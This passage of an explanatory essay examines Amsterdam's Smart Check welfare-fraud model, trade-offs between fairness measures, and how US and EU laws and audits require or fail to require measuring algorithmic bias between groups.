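A **change in the applicants** could explain that. The weights balanced the groups in past investigations, but the people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have been different. If the real difference between Western and non-Western applicants was smaller than the one in the training records, the correction would have overshot. The test on applications from 2021 and 2022 should have revealed such an error, unless the mix of applicants changed again afterward, which is possible because those applications date from the pandemic.

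**Chance** could also plausibly explain the gap. The 22% figure is a relative difference published without a confidence interval, and its reliability depends on how common wrong flags were. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no gap. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

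The last possibility is the **subjective target**. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the application did not need investigating, and investigators may disagree. The pilot's gaps went in the same direction as the caseworkers' gaps. This could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if the staff who checked flagged applications cleared women and Dutch people more readily, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged the application.

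The pilot cannot separate these explanations, because the applicants, the circumstances of the checks and the consequences of a flag all differed from the earlier test. To separate them, the city would have had to have both versions of the model and the caseworkers screen the same applications, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing the source of each flag. It would also have needed to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications. The earlier results are also hard to check, because the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets.

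### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports concludes from the case that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Something like this did happen in Amsterdam, where the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially as reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives.

But this was not mathematically guaranteed, as Lighthouse Reports claims. The impossibility results rule out closing all of these gaps at once, but they don't prevent all of them from shrinking. Take the first model, which correctly flagged about 209 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 137. Suppose that a better model correctly flagged 280 and wrongly flagged 150, and that nothing changed for non-Dutch applicants. The gaps, in percentage points, would be:

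| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.6 |

Every gap shrinks although the base rates are the same. The claim is closer to the truth when a developer can only move thresholds. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow three of these gaps but usually widen the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. This is because the remaining flags on non-Dutch people would be the most certain ones. New inputs or better records could ease the trade-off.

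### Other ways to correct a gap

The city could have kept the first model and set a **different threshold for each group**. This directly changes how many people are flagged, and staff can adjust the thresholds when results drift. But the city would have had to look up each applicant's nationality and treat people with the same score differently, which it had tried to avoid by leaving nationality out of the model.

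Another option is to add a **constraint to training**, so that the algorithm looks for the most accurate model whose gap stays below a limit. The limit applies to the training data, and later applicants may differ. Pymetrics constrained its hiring models this way, yet Bommasani and colleagues found that some of the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants when employers used them.

Neither method helps much if the labels are wrong. A **new target** might help, as it did for the health-risk score. Amsterdam could have investigated a random sample of applications and recorded how much money each error involved. These amounts would be a more objective target and would cover ordinary applicants, but the city would have to investigate people whom nobody suspects.

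### Equalizing by making results worse

A correction can also close a gap by harming the better-off group without helping anyone, which critics call leveling down. Amsterdam could have equalized its chosen measure by wrongly flagging 40 more of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. Both groups would then have had a rate of 17.7%, but no non-Dutch applicant would have avoided an investigation.

The city's handbook has a milder example, in which a school admits a larger share of male than female applicants. The school could equalize the rates by admitting fewer men, but the city considers it more sensible to admit more women. If the school has no spare places, it has to admit fewer men to do this, but that is not leveling down, because women gain the places that men lose.

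An equal burden seems a weak reason to investigate more people who have done nothing wrong, though some people would defend it for its own sake or hope that officials will take needless investigations more seriously once they affect everyone. Reporting each group's rate before and after a correction, alongside the gap, makes leveling down easy to spot. The pilot's reversed gap and rise in investigations aren't enough to tell whether non-Dutch applicants were any better off than under the first model.

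### The argument over withdrawal

Withdrawing Smart Check replaced its errors with those of the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, therefore called the withdrawal "a bit like no decision." Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct.

The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In a draft letter to the council, apparently written in 2024, the City of Amsterdam lists its existing safeguards. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. These may help, but none measures whether caseworkers wrongly flag some groups more than others.

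The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and others, had opposed the model from the start and told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate, and that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal.

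Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, accepted that caseworkers discriminate too and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the rising cost of living and the distrust that recipients face. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them.

Berkers and Chen are right that withdrawal needs the same scrutiny as the model. But the city had little reason to prefer Smart Check, which had not clearly reduced either bias or needless investigations in the pilot. The council's objection, that the city should not profile applicants at all, would also apply to a model with equal error rates.

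### Monitoring a correction after deployment

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which was reasonable on statistical grounds. The city would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate of wrong flags from a 12.2% rate. If the pilot's 1,600 applications came in over three months, a year would bring about 6,400, just enough to compare men and women but too few for smaller groups. Extending the pilot would also have meant investigating more people with a model that might be discriminating against them. The city could have avoided this by scoring applications in the background and leaving the decisions to caseworkers, though it would then have had to investigate a sample of the model's flags to find out which were right.

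*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) explains that the Dutch data protection authority advised in October 2024 that public bodies may use risk profiling without specific legislation if they meet five conditions. Two of these are to investigate and address the risk of discrimination in advance, and to check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. Amsterdam did both, and the second check found gaps that the first had missed.

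Evidence from systems in long-term use is still scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes how little researchers know about how public-sector AI behaves inside the organizations that use it. Research on Germany's employment service, for example, evaluated models that the service never deployed. *Applied and Filtered* audits five years of real decisions from a working public employment system, long enough to follow disparities over time. A pilot of a few months, like Amsterdam's, can reveal that a correction has failed but is too short to establish that a successful one will last.

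## What the law requires to be measured

Amsterdam chose for itself which groups to compare and which errors to count. Some laws specify both. Others forbid discrimination without requiring a particular measurement, so people discover a gap only if the system's owner looks for it or somebody sues.

| Rule | Groups | What it measures | Who sees the figures | Would it reveal a gap that an average hides? |
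|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment guidelines (1978) | Race, sex and ethnic groups | Selection rates for each job | The employer, and an agency or court if there is a case | Yes, if someone checks that job |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Selection or scoring rates for each tool, sometimes pooled across employers | The public | Often not |
| New York and Colorado insurance rules | Protected groups | Differences in results that accepted risk factors don't explain | The insurer and the regulator | Depends on the test |
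| US credit rule since July 2026 | None to compare | No results by group | Nobody | No |
| EU law on indirect discrimination | Groups that the statutes list | No fixed measure | The parties and the court | Only if a claimant has the evidence |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Groups on which the system will be used | Accuracy and possible bias, with no fixed measure | The developer, the authorities and partly the buyer | Possibly |

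### Job by job in US employment law

Liability for unequal impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. The company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. This excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, Congress in 1991 added the doctrine to Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute.

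Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that even when a practice produces unequal results, the employer can defend it as a business necessity. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less unequal results.

The federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, and testing the Pymetrics models job by job revealed gaps that did not appear in the pooled figures. But the guidelines do not require employers to compare groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. Rejected applicants rarely see anyone's results but their own, so they may have to sue to get the rest.

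One such lawsuit concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and been rejected every time. In 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday itself liable. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over from across the country pursue an age discrimination claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

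Even if the applicants obtain Workday's records, they will need results for each job, because an average over all its clients could hide gaps between groups.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires annual independent audits of software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), auditors must calculate separate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Employers must then publish the ratios and the number of applicants in each group.

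Publishing intersectional results is an advance on the federal guidelines, but the city weakened the test by letting auditors pool data. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool for different types of job. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out that the audit may include little or no data from the employer that publishes it.

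Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, they could omit a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to measure, but in an audit of 200 they would have to include a group of five.

For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers with thousands of applicants interview half of them, so the audit can miss a disparity at the cutoff they use. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women, which is an impact ratio of 0.33.

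Finally, the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. The guidance refers them to other discrimination laws for that.

### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

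In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. But the researchers could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, so applicants would often not know whether the figures were for the job they wanted.

Missing data made the figures even less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.91. Another 100 applicants have no recorded race. If all of them were Black, the tool would have recommended between 50 and 150 of 200 Black applicants, depending on how many of the other 100 it recommended. The ratio could then be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.36.

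When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The city's guidance prohibits auditors from filling these gaps with inferred data, such as race estimated from names and addresses. If they have too little real data, they can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and at least one relied on scores from a random number generator, so its results did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

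### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

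The small number of audits does not prove that most employers are breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions, and outsiders can seldom check.

### State rules on proxies

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people about AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The law forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, but it doesn't require regular measurement of results. The ZIP code ban is easy to understand, but it doesn't cover combinations of other inputs that could also act as proxies.

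Colorado passed a general law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before its requirements took effect. Colorado and New York have separate rules for insurers. Huang and Hooker report that both states require insurers to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate. Under New York's guidance, insurers that find a gap should look for a legitimate explanation and a less discriminatory alternative.

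The tests in these rules correspond to two standards, although neither state names them. The first concerns whether an input partly stands in for group membership, as in the coefficient-shift test. The second, called conditional demographic parity, concerns whether groups pay the same price once accepted risk factors are taken into account.

An insurer can pass one test and fail the other with the same prices. In Huang and Hooker's data on 34 Illinois car insurers, the first test flagged 16 companies, while all 34 failed the second. Their quotes were between $34 and $158 a year higher in ZIP codes where most residents were not white than in white areas of comparable risk. The result of the second test also depends heavily on which risk factors a regulator accepts, because a factor that itself reflects past inequality can make part of a price gap appear justified by risk.

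### The retreat from unequal-impact liability

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Federal Register, 2025), which set a policy of eliminating liability for unequal impact "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, review pending investigations and settlements, and begin repealing the rules that impose this liability on organizations with federal funding. It also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability, so those laws may be challenged too.

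Workers can still sue under Title VII because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but they can expect less help from the government. The planned withdrawal of the EEOC's part of the employment guidelines would also remove the official instruction to check each job.

The change goes further in lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed unequal impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used unequal impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB's new rule, in force since July 21, then removed the effects test, which had been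 in the credit regulations since 1977.

A lender must still check that its scores predict repayment, but the federal credit rule gives it no reason to compare the results by group. The lender from the first section could therefore pass this check while refusing half of the minority applicants who would have repaid.

Fair-housing advocates and two firms that test lending models for discrimination filed the first lawsuit against the rule on May 27, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The publication expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League's later suit is before a different court, in Massachusetts.

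### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Under EU law, unequal impact is indirect discrimination when a neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Intention does not matter, so the law can apply even when nobody chose the proxy an algorithm uses. But EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and a claimant needs evidence about other people's results.

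The law also protects only certain characteristics. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter. An apartment number is not a protected characteristic, so drivers who found the surcharge arbitrary would have no discrimination claim unless it put a protected group at a disadvantage.

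### The AI Act's duties on bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. They cover high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, the duties begin on December 2, 2027 for these uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

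Developers will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Their technical documentation must state the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. This comes close to requiring disaggregated evaluation. The authorities can demand the documentation, and buyers should receive the group results where appropriate, but the public has no general right to see them. For most high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance.

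The Act does not say which groups to compare, which error to count or how large a gap is acceptable. As Ceccon and colleagues observe, this gives developers flexibility but leaves them unsure what would satisfy the law. It also means a developer could report equal accuracy for two groups even if one of them receives most of the false accusations. Some vagueness is hard to avoid when one statute covers so many uses, which is why Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2018 for separate rules in each sector.

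Many audits would also miss a biased target. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the health-risk score to argue that an audit should identify who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what proxy they used for the real aim. The AI Act partly covers this by requiring developers of high-risk systems to document their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who had to write that cost represents medical need might notice that the target is biased.

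Public bodies and some private users will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights and which groups it could harm. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the Act only encourages them to involve those groups.

### The case against liability for unequal impact

The critics' main argument, set out in Executive Order 14281, is that if unequal results can lead to a ruinous lawsuit, a business will balance its results by race to avoid the risk, which means treating people as members of groups. An employer might also drop a useful test because one group does worse on it. On lending, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that regulators had stretched the statute beyond its text and relied on disparities without showing what caused them.

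New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful unequal treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. Huang and Hooker also cite research suggesting that firms invest less in accurate models if they expect to have to equalize results.

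But the order overstates the law in describing a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. Employers can justify a gap in results, and Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores or set different cutoffs by race. The critics' argument is stronger as a prediction that cautious firms will equalize results because doing so may cost less than a legal defense.

### The case for keeping it

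The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), one of the groups suing the CFPB, argues that the new credit rule reverses 50 years of protection and allows widespread discrimination. The best argument for this view is that a model can discriminate through proxies nobody intended. In the 1980s, an employee of a British medical school wrote a program to imitate its past admissions decisions and gave women and non-white applicants negative weights, which anyone who read the program could find. A developer today could train a model on the same decisions and, without intending to discriminate, get much the same result from other inputs. The model would have no explicit weights for sex or race to find.

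An algorithm can disadvantage a group without imitating a biased decision. Lambrecht and Tucker found in 2019 that an algorithm showed advertisements for science and technology careers to fewer women than men because other advertisers had made women's attention more expensive. Huang and Hooker explain that the algorithm was only minimizing costs. A rule against intentional discrimination would therefore not cover this case.

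Laws other than liability for unequal impact can also reach such cases. The AI Act requires developers to look for bias whether or not anyone sues, and Illinois bans one proxy outright. But a duty to look achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings, as Local Law 144 shows. Liability gives firms a reason to act, and searching for an equally useful alternative model can reduce a gap between groups without quotas or different cutoffs. Some critics would still object, because choosing between models by their racial results takes race into account.

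### Firms that cannot check themselves

A firm may also lack the data to check for disparities, as US lenders often do because the law limits when they can ask about race. Firms that can obtain the data may prefer not to hold it, because they risk seeming to use race in their decisions and a measured gap can become evidence in a lawsuit. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings from opponents in a lawsuit. That may encourage honest checks, but it also keeps the results from the people affected.

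EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not included, so firms can compare men with women more easily than they can compare ethnic groups. The AI Act permits the use of sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must first show that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

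This removes a legal obstacle, but if most applicants decline to state their ethnicity, a European employer will still have the same gaps in its records as the employers in New York.
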